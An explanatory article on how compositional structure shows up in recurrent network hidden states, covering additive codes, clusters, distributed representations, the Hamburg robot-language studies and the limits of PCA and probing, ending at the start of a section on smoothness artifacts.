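# How Compositional Structure Appears in the Hidden States of Neural Networks: Clusters, Gradual Emergence, PCA and Probing

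## Compositional structure, clusters and distributed codes

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units. Training adjusts the connections between these units until the network can do a task. The units' activity has compositional structure when each part of an input or task makes its own contribution to the activity, and makes the same contribution wherever it appears. For example, a network with this structure has one pattern of activity for "banana" and another for "push left", and both are present when it has to describe a banana being pushed to the left. A network without this structure could have a separate, unrelated pattern for every whole scene.

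The difference matters most for scenes that were not in the training data. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of a pink elephant, which people can picture at once if they know pink things and know elephants. Many researchers expect that a network with this ability keeps the parts separate somewhere inside. Studies of robots that learned to connect actions with sentences raised the question of whether the internal states of recurrent networks fall into distinct groups, one for each action or object. The answer depends on the meaning of "cluster", "distributed" and "gradual", each of which has at least two meanings in the literature.

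### The hidden state

A recurrent network takes in a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. That memory is the hidden state, h, a vector with one number for each unit. At every step the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current input x:

h(t) = f(W_rec h(t − 1) + W_in x(t) + b)

W_rec and W_in are tables of connection weights, and b is a constant offset for each unit. The activation function f acts on every unit separately. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, while softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), gives only positive values. A further set of weights turns the hidden state into an output. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) uses a version in which the state moves gradually toward the value of f(...), at a rate that depends on a time constant, instead of jumping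 there as in the formula above.

Two gated variants are common. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second memory vector and uses learned gates to control what enters it, what stays and what reaches the hidden state. A gated recurrent unit network (GRU) has no second vector and uses two gates to blend the old hidden state with a newly computed candidate. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) trained GRUs to copy short strings of digits. In the simplest of these networks, one half read the digits one at a time and updated its hidden state after each. The other half had to reproduce the whole string from the final hidden state, so that vector had to hold everything the network retained about the digits and their order.

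A hidden state of 256 numbers is a point in a space with too many dimensions to plot directly. Researchers therefore often start with principal component analysis (PCA), which rotates the data onto perpendicular axes ordered from most to least variance, and plot the data along the first two or three.

### Parts that add up

A factor is a property of the input or task that varies independently of the others, such as action, object or colour. A combination is one setting of all the factors, such as "push left, yellow, banana". Five actions, six objects and four colours already make 120 combinations. Compositional generalization is correct behaviour on combinations that did not appear in training but whose parts all did.

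In a compositional representation each factor makes its own contribution, unchanged from one combination to the next. The simplest version is a sum. For action a, object o and colour c,

mean hidden state = m + u_a + v_o + w_c + interaction

Here m is a baseline, u_a is a vector that depends only on the action, v_o depends only on the object, and w_c depends only on the colour. The interaction is the part of the mean that no sum of this form can account for. With three factors, it can include effects of particular pairs, such as one action with one object, and effects of the full triple. A code has additive structure when the interaction is zero.

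Two actions, two objects and two units are enough to see how this works. Let h₀₀ be the mean state for the first action with the first object, h₁₀ the mean after a change of action only, h₀₁ after a change of object only, and h₁₁ after both. Suppose the four means are (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). They are the corners of a parallelogram, here a rectangle. Changing the action adds (3, 0) whichever object is present, and changing the object adds (0, 1) whichever action is. Hence

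h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀ = (0, 0)

Now move the last corner to (2, 2). The same calculation gives (−1, 1), and that is the interaction: something in the state for the second action with the second object that neither supplies alone. (With h₀₀ as the baseline, the whole interaction falls on the fourth corner. Taking m as the average of all four means spreads it over the corners instead, a quarter of it on each, with alternating signs.)

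The parallelogram also explains why additive codes are attractive for generalization. If the interaction is zero, three corners determine the fourth. In the larger example, the mean states of 13 combinations (a baseline plus one for each remaining action, object and colour) determine all 120.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a stronger result for factors with two values each. If a linear readout trained by gradient descent on a permitted subset of combinations always generalizes to the rest, then the representation must be additive, and the directions for different factors must be perpendicular. The proof assumes that retraining on any other permitted subset leaves the readout's probabilities exactly the same, a strict condition that real models need not meet. The pretrained vision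 models they measured were only partly additive, scoring about 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 is a perfect sum, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline.

Lippl and Stachenfeld started from a fixed representation, in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, and studied models that learn only a readout on top of it. For inputs with two parts, such a model's response to a training example has the form f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂, with one value for each part and one for the pair. On a new pair the third term drops out, because the model never saw that pair. The response can then be wrong if training put into f₁₂ some of what belonged in f₁ and f₂, a failure they call memorization leak. So a network can get new combinations wrong even when its representation respects the parts. This does not contradict the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, since similarity by shared parts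 is a weaker condition than additivity and allows an interaction between the parts.

A plain sum of vectors doesn't record which item plays which role. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector gives the same result whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. One remedy is to transform each vector according to its role before adding, as in Ax + By with two different matrices A and B. McCoy and colleagues fitted a related scheme to their GRUs, in which the string 5, 2, 4 is a sum of vectors for "5 in first place", "2 in second place" and "4 in third place". Whether a code counts as additive therefore depends on which factors the researcher chooses, since a sum of digit vectors can fit a hidden state poorly even when a sum of vectors for digits in specific places fits it very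 well.

### Clusters, and two meanings of "gradual"

Suppose a researcher records the hidden state on a thousand trials in a table, with a row for each trial and a column for each unit. Grouping the rows gives state clusters, which are dense groups of hidden states with few states between them. Grouping the columns gives unit clusters, which are sets of units that are active for the same tasks or factors. Papers use "clusters" for both, but either kind can exist without the other.

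State clusters are also distinct from additive structure. If individual trials in the rectangle example scatter around the four means by about 0.2 in every direction, they form four clean clusters. If the scatter is about 0.7, the two actions, which lie 3 apart, still form separate groups, but the two objects, which lie only 1 apart, overlap. The four means are the same in both cases and their interaction is still zero, so the code remains additive in both factors even when only one of them forms clusters.

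The objects in that second version are an example of graded structure, where objects are separated by factor to some degree at one moment, with no clear gap. Authors might well call this "gradual", but they also use that word for gradual emergence, where structure grows over the course of training. Graded structure is visible in a single snapshot of the network, while seeing gradual emergence takes several. Sharp clusters may take a long time to form, and an arrangement without gaps may appear early and stay as it is. Emergence can also happen in steps. In *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), recurrent networks learned to combine sequences of elements from a mathematical group, and they acquired the basic components of the group's structure one at a time during training.

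### Clustered or not, compositional or not

Yang and colleagues (2019), who trained each of their recurrent networks on 20 cognitive tasks, argued that the clustering of units and compositionality are independent properties. A network can have both, only one, or neither.

A randomly connected network can have neither clusters nor additive compositional structure. It can mix the stimulus and the task instruction in a high-dimensional space, so that every unit responds to a combination of both. With enough units, a readout can still pick out the right answer for each task. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that a very wide random network still preserves similarity by shared parts, so a red circle stays closer to a blue circle than to a blue square, but it generally loses additivity. If K₂, K₁ and K₀ are the similarities (dot products) of two states that share two parts, one part or none, then in the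 two-by-two case the squared length of h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀ is 4(K₂ + K₀ − 2K₁). Additivity requires this to be zero, which happens only if K₁ lies exactly halfway between K₂ and K₀, and a nonlinear activation function usually moves it away from that midpoint.

Hidden states can be clustered without being compositional. This happens when each task has its own population of units and related tasks share none. The extreme form is a local code for combinations, in which one unit stands for red circles, another for red squares, and so on. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this code with coloured shapes, an example taken from Thorpe (1989). The code is easy to mistake for a compositional one, because a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression trained to read a factor from hidden states) will find "red" without error by adding up all the red units. But the hidden states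 for a red circle and a red square have no component for red in common.

Cross-condition generalization, the accuracy of a probe on combinations left out of its training, can distinguish a local code from an additive one. In the local code, if the red square is left out, its unit is never active during training, so the probe can't learn that this unit indicates red. Researchers can also use an intervention, which edits the hidden state to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. In an additive code, subtracting the state for a blue circle from the state for a red circle and adding the result to the state for a blue square produces the state for a red square. In the local code, the same edit produces a meaningless mixture in which the blue-square unit is still on.

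In a code that is both clustered and compositional, tasks that need the same operation use the same population of units. Driscoll and colleagues describe something close to this in networks that reused one mechanism for holding a direction in memory across all the tasks that needed such a memory. When the activation function allowed only positive values, clusters of units carried out these reusable operations.

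*Compositional without unit clusters.* In the rectangle from the previous case, the first unit carries only the action and the second only the object. Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves the four means to (0, 0), (2.12, 2.12), (−0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 2.83), rounded to two decimals, so both units now respond to both factors. The sum h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀ is still (0, 0). It stays zero under any linear mixing Q, because Qh₁₁ − Qh₁₀ − Qh₀₁ + Qh₀₀ = Q(h₁₁ − h₁₀ − h₀₁ + h₀₀) = Q0 = 0. A rotation also leaves all distances between states unchanged, so any state clusters survive while the unit clusters disappear.

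Likewise, the amount of overlap between states for different tasks does not show whether a network is compositional. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (2026) attributes compositional structure both to an ordinary multitask recurrent network, whose states for different tasks lie in nearly the same subspace, and to a network that adds a bank of adapters to a common core and keeps the tasks in highly separate subspaces.

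### Distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the classic definition of a distributed code, in which each item involves many units and each unit takes part in many items, whereas a local representation gives each entity its own unit. The chapter describes distributed representations as one way of implementing structured schemes in a network, and warns against reading them as the opposite of an orderly code made of parts. In its example, the patterns for different apes share a part, so what a network learns about chimpanzees carries over to gorillas.

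A distributed code need not be compositional. Four colours and four shapes give 16 combinations, and four on-off units have 16 patterns, one for each combination. If the first two units encode the colour and the last two the shape, each unit is on for half of the combinations, and the code is exactly the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. If the 16 patterns are then randomly reassigned to the combinations, each unit is still on for half of them, so the code is as distributed as before, but the additive structure is almost certainly gone. For this reason, Olah separates two meanings of "distributed". One is composition, where independent features combine to describe an item, and the other is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units. He sets aside as trivial a third meaning, in which a code is just a rotated version of one that isn't distributed.

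That third sense may be trivial as geometry, but it causes confusion in practice. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on 11 cognitive tasks, picked two that have no computation in common, and tried to disable each while sparing the other. In a tanh network, removing selected units scored 0.00 on their index of separation. Removing directions after a learned rotation scored 0.37, and using a more flexible linear transformation raised the score to 0.47. In a softplus network, where separation was stronger, removing units was enough to score 0.59. Because the two tasks share no computation, the result bears on whether functions can be separated but leaves open whether related tasks reuse parts. It does show that examining single units can miss separable functions, so failing to find specialised units is not evidence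 against composition. Finding them wouldn't prove composition either, because a network with a separate population of units for every combination would also have specialised units.

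## The robot-language networks that raised the question

The two robot studies that raised the question of clusters came from the University of Hamburg. In 2020 a group there plotted the hidden activity of networks that described a robot's actions, and saw clusters in some of the plots. In 2021 a group with some of the same members measured how often a different network correctly described combinations absent from its training. The group drew a conclusion about hidden states from those accuracies, without having examined any hidden states.

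### A robot with three senses

*Crossmodal Language Grounding in an Embodied Neurocognitive Model* (Heinrich, Yao and colleagues, 2020) used recordings of NICO, a humanoid robot that played the part of an infant at a table of toys. NICO performed four fixed motions on 30 objects, which differed in properties such as shape, colour, texture and weight. Microphones recorded sound, a camera recorded video, and sensors in the arm recorded the position and current of its motors. This gave 240 recordings of up to 740 time steps, each with a description of up to four words, such as "scoot heavy green car". In the main experiments, the network had to produce the description phoneme by phoneme.

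The networks were continuous-time recurrent networks, in which each unit has a timescale τ that determines how slowly it changes. With a time step of 1, the internal state z and activation y of the units follow

z(t) = (1 − 1/τ) z(t − 1) + (1/τ)(W x(t) + V y(t − 1) + b), y(t) = f(z(t))

where W holds the input weights and V the recurrent weights. A unit with τ = 2 replaces half of its internal state at every step, while one with τ = 70 replaces only a seventieth. In the version that Heinrich and colleagues analysed most closely, training also adjusted the timescale of each unit. The slowest units in the sensory networks ended up near τ = 650, slow enough to accumulate information over a whole recording.

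Each sense had its own network, and some of the slowest units in that network served as its summary of the recording. A fourth network produced the description from a similar set of units. Training linked these sets, and Heinrich and colleagues call the linked units cell assemblies, after the neuroscience term for groups of connected neurons that together represent a concept. Their plots show only these summary units, so they omit part of the hidden state, including the faster units.

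The group trained every setup ten times on different random splits of the data, with 12.5% of the recordings (30 of the 240) for testing. It also built an extended set of 2,880 examples by swapping in synonyms and adding slight noise to the sensory data. Accuracy on test recordings depended on which senses the network received:

| Input | Original recordings | Extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, joints and vision | 43.3% | 35.5% |
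| Joints and vision | 44.3% | 34.6% |
| Sound and vision | 41.8% | 35.0% |
| Sound and joints | 35.7% | 33.7% |
| Vision only | 44.4% | 33.8% |
| Joints only | 39.0% | 29.7% |
| Sound only | 35.9% | 31.6% |

Fully correct descriptions were rare. A baseline network without slow units scored 25.5% even though none of its descriptions were entirely correct, so the percentages evidently include credit for individual phonemes. On the original recordings, vision alone scored highest, but its lead over all three senses together was not statistically significant.

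### Clusters that depended on the input

Heinrich and colleagues used principal component analysis to see how the summary units arranged the recordings. They plotted the first two components, which usually explained more than 60% of the variance. The results differed for each sense.

In the vision network, recordings formed clusters by action and by object shape. The group found similar clusters for colour but did not include those plots. In the joint network, the clusters for action were especially clear, but different shapes overlapped strongly, as did different colours, weights and degrees of softness. The sound network had no clear clusters, whether sound was the only input or one of three. When sound was paired with one other sense, its units tended slightly toward that sense's clusters. The network that produced the descriptions mostly had a mixture of the sensory networks' arrangements.

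Heinrich and colleagues trace these differences to the recordings. A person looking at the motor currents can easily tell actions apart but can hardly tell a heavy object from a light one. The sound recordings reveal little about the objects beyond the friction of heavy and light ones, and the motor noise only sometimes reveals the action. So the clusters largely matched distinctions that were already easy to detect in the input.

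This matters most for vision, because the video first went through VGG16, an image-recognition network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. Some grouping by shape may therefore have existed before the recurrent network learned anything. The study reports no comparison with the raw inputs or with an untrained recurrent network, either of which would have shown how much of the clustering came from training.

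The evidence for the clusters is also visual. Heinrich and colleagues chose plots they considered representative and computed no statistic for how tight or separate the groups were. They point out that two components give only one perspective on the activity. Groups that overlap in such a plot could still be separate in the remaining dimensions, so "no clusters for sound" means that no clusters were visible in that plane.

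The clusters also do not correspond closely to accuracy. The sound-only network had no visible clusters, yet it scored 35.9%, less than nine points below the vision-only network. Part of that score may come from regularities in the order of phonemes, which a network can learn without recognising the action or the object. The random splits held out recordings rather than chosen combinations of parts, so the 2020 results say little about compositional generalization, which was the subject of the next study.

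### Four held-out combinations

Eisermann, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization in Multimodal Language Learning from Simulation*, replaced the real robot with a simulated arm so that they could control exactly which combinations appeared in training. The arm could push an object left or right, pick it up or put it down. With nine objects and six colours, the full design had 216 combinations of action, object and colour.

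The network received camera images (again through VGG16), six joint angles and words. These inputs fed a single LSTM layer with 256 units, which produced a description such as "push left yellow banana" after the action. To encourage the network to learn the words more independently, the researchers often asked for only one or two parts of the sentence during training, so the task itself somewhat favored treating the parts separately.

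Four combinations never appeared in training. In these, the arm pushed a white football or a yellow banana to the left, or a brown bottle or a red ring to the right. Training did include the same objects, in the same colours, pushed the opposite way. The test set had 500 examples of each held-out combination, and a description counted as correct only if the whole sentence was right. Every training set had 5,000 interactions, so sets with more combinations had fewer examples of each.

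The table gives the average accuracy on held-out combinations over three training runs per condition. The first figure in each cell is for training with only the two push actions, and the second is for training with all four actions.

| Objects and colours in training | One object visible | With a distractor object | One object, no joint data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 objects, one colour each | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
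| 9 objects, one colour each, test colours not shared | 18.0% / 26.6% | 0.0% / 1.3% | 5.1% / 0.1% |
| 9 objects, one colour each, test colours shared | 37.5% / 48.6% | 0.1% / 0.7% | 12.1% / 0.2% |
| 4 objects, six colours | 63.4% / 66.1% | 9.6% / 10.3% | 47.1% / 6.7% |
| 9 objects, six colours | 67.5% / 65.6% | 16.2% / 15.8% | 50.3% / 19.3% |

The training data make the zeros in the first row less surprising. Four objects of one colour each and two pushes give only eight combinations, and four of them were held out. In the remaining four, the football and the banana always went right and the bottle and the ring always went left. A network could get every training example right by naming the direction from the object, without attending to the movement. Adding picking up and putting down raised the number of training combinations to 12, but each object was still pushed in only one direction.

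More colours and objects weakened that link. With two actions and one visible object, the network scored 95.0% on familiar combinations and 0% on new ones in the simplest condition. With four objects in six colours the scores were 84.5% and 63.4%, and with nine objects in six colours they were 76.5% and 67.5%. The gap shrank from 95 points to 21 and then to 9, which shows the improvement more clearly than the raw accuracies do. In the richest condition, most of the remaining errors were of a kind the network also made on familiar combinations.

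Shared colours also helped. Eisermann and colleagues write that, with one object in view, the network would generalize to pushing the yellow banana left only if other yellow objects had moved left in training. Their results support a weaker claim, since accuracy was still 18.0% and 26.6% when no other object had the test colours.

Adding a distractor object reduced accuracy on new combinations to between 0% and 16%. The network had to identify which of two visible objects the arm was moving, which the researchers relate to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong together. In the richest distractor conditions, accuracy was only about 40% to 46% even on the training data. With four objects of one colour each, by contrast, the network scored over 95% in training and 0% on the new combinations.

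Removing the joint angles reduced accuracy in every condition that had been above zero. With two actions, nine objects and six colours, it fell from 67.5% to 50.3%. With four actions it fell much further, from 65.6% to 19.3%, but training accuracy also fell, from 84.2% to 27.6%. This larger drop is weak evidence about composition because the network had not learned the familiar combinations either.

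The researchers believed that the joint data led the network to separate the action from the colour and object in its hidden activity. This would fit the 2020 plots, in which the joint network had clusters for action and little else. Or the joint angles may have helped simply because they made the direction easier to detect. We can't tell which explanation is right from accuracy alone.

### Does graded accuracy mean gradual emergence?

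In their discussion, Eisermann and colleagues expect separable activation patterns for actions, objects and colours in a network that generalizes well. They leave open whether and how such patterns could be identified in their own network. From the varying accuracies, they argue that any compositional representations in it would be "emerging rather gradually than in a clear-cut manner".

The argument does not show that structure emerges gradually during training. Every figure in the table comes from networks at the end of training, and each condition used separate networks trained on different data. Accuracy rose from one dataset to the next, but it could have done so even if each network had acquired its structure suddenly.

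It does not establish graded structure either. An accuracy of 50% over four combinations could mean that the network describes each of them correctly half the time. It could also mean that the network always describes two of them correctly and always fails on the other two, in which case the result would be all-or-nothing.

Eisermann and colleagues report that performance differed significantly between the four combinations. When they trained the network with two visible objects and six colours, it recognised the white football pushed left more often than the other three, and they suggest that its accuracy on this combination came close to the level for scenes with one object. In the richest distractor condition with two actions, the average was 16.2%, so the four accuracies must add up to about 65%. If accuracy on the football combination were 60%, the other three would average less than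 2%.

Averaging over training runs is less of a concern. For six colours and one visible object, the standard deviation between the three runs was only about 3 to 6 points, so the average is not a mix of some networks near 100% and others near 0%. But performance can still vary widely between combinations even when the runs have similar averages.

Scoring whole sentences adds another difficulty. If a network gets the action, the colour and the object each right 87% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets about 66% of sentences right. If it names every object and colour correctly but always gets the action wrong, it scores 0%. A network can therefore score 0% even when its hidden states represent two of the three factors very well. The memorization leak that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe shows that a network can give wrong answers even when its representation reflects all the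 parts.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports that vision models formed structured internal representations when their training examples were diverse, and that more data alone was not enough. This makes it more plausible that the Hamburg LSTM had more compositional hidden states after training on more colours. However, the finding relates datasets to finished networks and does not show how structure develops during training.

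Eisermann and colleagues also suggest that compositional generalization requires a separate discrete representation for each factor. They compare this with Hopfield networks, recurrent networks whose activity settles into one of a fixed set of patterns. The suggested requirement is too strong, because an additive code need not form clusters.

In their summary of the earlier study, clusters emerged for actions and, to a lesser degree, for objects and colours. This has probably added to the confusion, because it leaves out the input streams and so reads as though one network had strong clusters for actions and weaker ones for everything else. Heinrich and colleagues found clusters for all three in the vision network, for actions alone in the joint network and for none in the sound network. The summary may rank actions first only because two of the three senses made actions easy to tell apart,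 while one did so for shapes and colours.

### Later work in Hamburg

Members of the group later examined hidden activity in a different kind of network. In *Language Model-Based Paired Variational Autoencoders for Robotic Language Learning*, Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues (2022) trained two linked autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a short vector and then rebuild it from that vector. One handled descriptions such as "push green slowly", and the other the robot's joint movements and camera images. With cubes in six colours, the LSTM-based system described every held-out test pattern correctly.

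Their principal component analysis found speed along the first component, colour along the third and action type along the sixth. A plot of only the first two components, like those from 2020, would have left out the components for colour and action type. They found no direction for whether the object was on the left or the right, possibly because the descriptions never mentioned the side and training pulled the vector for each movement toward the vector for its description. The training objective also pushed mismatched pairs apart, so it directly produced at least some of the arrangement by meaning. This arrangement is not evidence that a network trained only to produce sentences, like the 2021 LSTM, would arrange its hidden states the same way.

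Volquardsen, Lee and colleagues (2022) followed up the 2021 study directly in *More Diverse Training, Better Compositionality! Evidence from Multimodal Language Learning*. They combined an LSTM encoder and decoder with a vision network trained alongside them. This system outperformed the earlier one and could handle several visible objects. To find out why, they visualized which parts of the input most influenced the network's output. A model trained on scenes with several objects ignored the irrelevant ones, while a model trained on single objects did not. This helps explain the failures with distractors, but it doesn't show how the hidden state combines an action, an object and a colour.

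Lee and Wermter, two of the researchers behind the 2021 study, now lead a project at Universität Hamburg that explicitly addresses emergence over training, *Lifelong Multimodal Language Learning by Explaining and Exploiting Compositional Knowledge (LUMO)*. The German research foundation DFG, which funds the project, lists its start as 2025. The researchers plan to examine how concepts and relations form inside multimodal models during training. Their working hypothesis is that a concept's features occupy a region of the model's internal space. These regions could be clusters separated by gaps, or they could border directly on one another.

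## What principal component analysis shows and hides

The Hamburg group's 2020 plots showed only the first two principal components. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks the dimensions of the hidden state by variance alone, so such a plot leaves out the dimensions with less variance.

### The procedure

A researcher first decides which hidden states to analyse, for instance the state at the last time step of each trial, or the state at every step. These states fill a table with n rows, one for each state, and N columns, one for each unit. Subtracting the average state h̄ from every row centres the cloud of points on zero. The next step is the covariance matrix,

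C = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(hᵢ − h̄)ᵀ

which has N rows and N columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and its other entries record how strongly each pair of units varies together. The principal axes are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches or shrinks without turning:

C v_k = λ_k v_k

The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the states along v_k, and dividing it by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives that component's share of the total variance. Sorting by eigenvalue puts the direction of greatest variance first. The position of state i on component k is v_k · (hᵢ − h̄). The usual plot uses the positions on two components as coordinates and colours each point by its action, object or other factor.

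The colours are added to the plot last, and C contains no information about them. So when points of one colour gather in one part of the plot, the method can't have used the colours to place them there. But C also contains no information about gaps between groups of points. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, draw three datasets with identical principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several such clouds, and a set of points that trace the outline of a dinosaur. A large eigenvalue means that the states spread widely in some direction, whether in two tight groups or in one even band.

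### Elman's sentences

Language researchers have long used PCA to study hidden states. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, trained a recurrent network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number, some verbs required an object while others forbade one, and relative clauses could separate a subject from its verb, as in "boy who boys chase chases boy". The input code for each word was arbitrary and did not indicate whether the word was a noun or a verb, singular or plural. The network predicted well, with an average cosine of 0.85 between its output and the true probabilities of the next word, where 1 would mean identical directions.

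Elman then froze the weights, ran the training sentences through the network, saved the hidden state after each word and computed the principal components of these states. He plotted the paths of a few chosen sentences along these axes, word by word. He had used hierarchical clustering before but considered it a poor tool for this purpose, because it groups similar states and shows little about how the network moves from one state to the next.

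Different components captured different parts of the grammar. Component 2 separated sentences with singular subjects from sentences with plural ones, and the separation lasted through an intervening relative clause until the main verb. Components 1 and 3 together separated subject nouns from object nouns and the three classes of verb from one another. Component 4 separated nouns from verbs. Elman plotted component 1 against component 11 to examine embedded clauses. In that plot, a relative clause traced roughly the same path as the main clause, shifted to one side. A clause inside the relative clause shifted the path again, although the pattern degraded after about three levels.

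From this he concluded that a network with a distributed code can represent grammatical structure, which critics of such networks had doubted. He also concluded that the network has no representation of a word in isolation, because the hidden state after a word always reflects the words before it. This is harder to reconcile with the idea of reusable parts. In his account, words are cues that move the network from one state to another, rather than building blocks that stay the same when combined.

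A code that added a "depth" vector to a common clause pattern would produce this repeated, shifted path. Elman did not measure how exact the repetition was, so the plots suggest additive structure but do not establish it. He chose the components after looking along various dimensions, and he illustrated each one with a handful of sentences, some of which had not occurred in training. The paths also separated successive relative clauses in a case where the network did not need to distinguish them for the prediction task. A difference that is clear in a PCA plot may therefore not affect the network's output.

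### A factor that the plot misses

Elman had to look at the eleventh principal component to see clause depth. A small calculation shows how a factor can rank this low even when the network encodes it almost perfectly.

For example, hidden states might have 100 dimensions and encode three independent factors, each with two equally common values. The factors shift the state by ±3, ±2 and ±0.5 along three perpendicular axes, and every dimension also has random noise with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1). A shift of ±a contributes a variance of a², so the total variance is 9 + 4 + 0.25 + 100 × 0.01 = 14.25.

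| Component | Main source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First factor | 9.01 | 63.2% |
| 2 | Second factor | 4.01 | 28.1% |
| 3 | Third factor | 0.26 | 1.8% |
| 4 to 100 | Noise | 0.01 each | 0.07% each |

The first two principal components explain 91% of the variance, but a plot of them does not separate the points by the third factor. The points form four tight clusters, one for each combination of the first two factors, and each cluster contains an even mixture of both values of the third.

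Yet the two means of the third factor lie 1 apart, which is ten standard deviations of the noise. A linear probe with its threshold halfway between them is wrong only when the noise exceeds five standard deviations in the wrong direction, about once in 3.5 million trials. The third factor also forms clean clusters along component 3. They are missing from the plot only because the other two factors produce larger shifts. A factor's prominence in PCA depends on its share of the total variance, whereas a probe's accuracy depends on how large the factor's shift is relative to the noise.

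Conversely, a network can encode a factor precisely without forming clusters in any dimension. Suppose the factor is a direction of movement, θ, which can take any value around the circle, and the mean state is (3 cos θ, 3 sin θ) with the same noise as before. The plot is an unbroken ring, but a linear probe for cos θ and sin θ recovers the angle to within about 2 degrees. If the researcher tests only four directions, 90 degrees apart, the same network produces four compact clusters. A study with five actions and six objects also tests only a few values of each factor, so part of the clustering in its plots may come from the design of the experiment.

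The worked example is also easy for PCA because its factors lie on perpendicular axes. If two factors shift the state by ±1 along directions only 60 degrees apart, neither principal axis lines up with either factor. The first axis runs midway between them, with a variance of 1.5. Along it, the combinations in which both factors are positive fall at +1.73, those in which both are negative fall at −1.73, and the two mixed combinations both fall at 0. The code is still perfectly additive, but a reader who sees three groups on that axis might look for a factor with three values.

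### Which moments, and which averages

The choice of which hidden states to include as rows in the table can change what PCA shows as much as the network itself can. In Elman's simple sentences, singular and plural subjects gave different states until the main verb and then nearly identical ones. If he had collected only the states at the end of each sentence, component 2 could not have shown this difference, and the network might have seemed not to represent subject number.

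Collecting states from every moment has a different drawback, because change over time also adds variance. Suppose that the states in the worked example drift along a fourth perpendicular axis, from −5 early in the trial to +5 late, and that the researcher pools both moments. The first component now captures time, with 64% of the variance, and the second component captures the first factor, with 23%. The second factor, with 10%, falls to the third component and no longer appears in the plot, although its encoding has not changed.

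Recordings from the brain have the same problem. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) analysed 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared two vibrations applied to a fingertip three seconds apart. The first six components accounted for 69% of the variance. They mostly reflected change over time, and several depended on both the stimulus and the monkey's decision.

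Averaging can make clusters look cleaner than they are. In the rectangle example at the start, the two objects lay 1 apart and single trials scattered by 0.7, so the objects overlapped. Averaging 49 trials for each combination reduces the scatter to 0.7/√49 = 0.1. The averages then form neat groups, although a single hidden state could easily fall on the wrong side. Since the network works with single states, only a plot of single states can show state clusters. A plot of averages is useful for seeing how the means are arranged. Averaging over time can also erase a factor. If an action shifts the state one way early in a trial and the opposite way later, the two shifts can cancel out.

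### Variance and use are different things

The three shifts in the worked example were arbitrary, but trained networks also have large inequalities of this kind. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, traced some of them to their causes. They trained feedforward networks, which have no memory from step to step, on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had to report two independent features. The easy one was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which no weighted sum of the inputs can reveal.

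The networks learned both features, with perfect accuracy on inputs they had not seen. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then used linear regression to measure how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature's value could predict. The easy feature predicted over 50% and the hard one around 5%, although both had the same role at that layer, each feeding one yes-or-no output.

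A plot of the first two components showed two clusters, split by the easy feature, and almost no sign of the hard feature, which appeared on the third component. When the researchers trained networks on two, three and four easy features, the hard feature moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components respectively. In one network, accuracy on the easy feature remained perfect when they kept only the top two components, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Shifting hidden states along the direction for the hard feature flipped the network's answer for it, usually without changing the answer for the easy one, so the network was using a direction that a standard plot leaves out.

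Two things explain most of the gap. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still dominated. A network can also represent a hard feature in more than one way. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the intermediate steps leave different patterns. The gap vanished only when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted all the variance tied to its four inputs, in whatever form.

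Features present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. The researchers connect this to learning order, since the network trains on common features more often, but part of the difference follows from how variance is calculated. A factor that is present with probability p and moves the state by a distance d contributes a variance of p(1 − p)d², which is 0.25d² at 50% and 0.09d² at 10%. A factor present in 10% of the examples therefore has little more than a third of the variance of one present in half, even if both have exactly the same effect on the hidden state.

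The direction of the bias varies. In some image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour faster. Feedforward networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, could favour the hard feature under certain training algorithms. The experiments also covered transformers, but none of the networks were recurrent, so the size of the effect in an LSTM or GRU is still an open question.

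This adds a second possible reason for the overlap of shapes and colours in the Hamburg joint network. Besides receiving little information about the object, the network may have encoded that information in directions with little variance, much as the later system of Özdemir and colleagues encoded colour and action type outside its first two components.

### Curves that come from smoothness

A plot can also show a pattern unrelated to the task. This is most likely when the rows of the table are successive moments of one process, because neighbouring rows are then similar.

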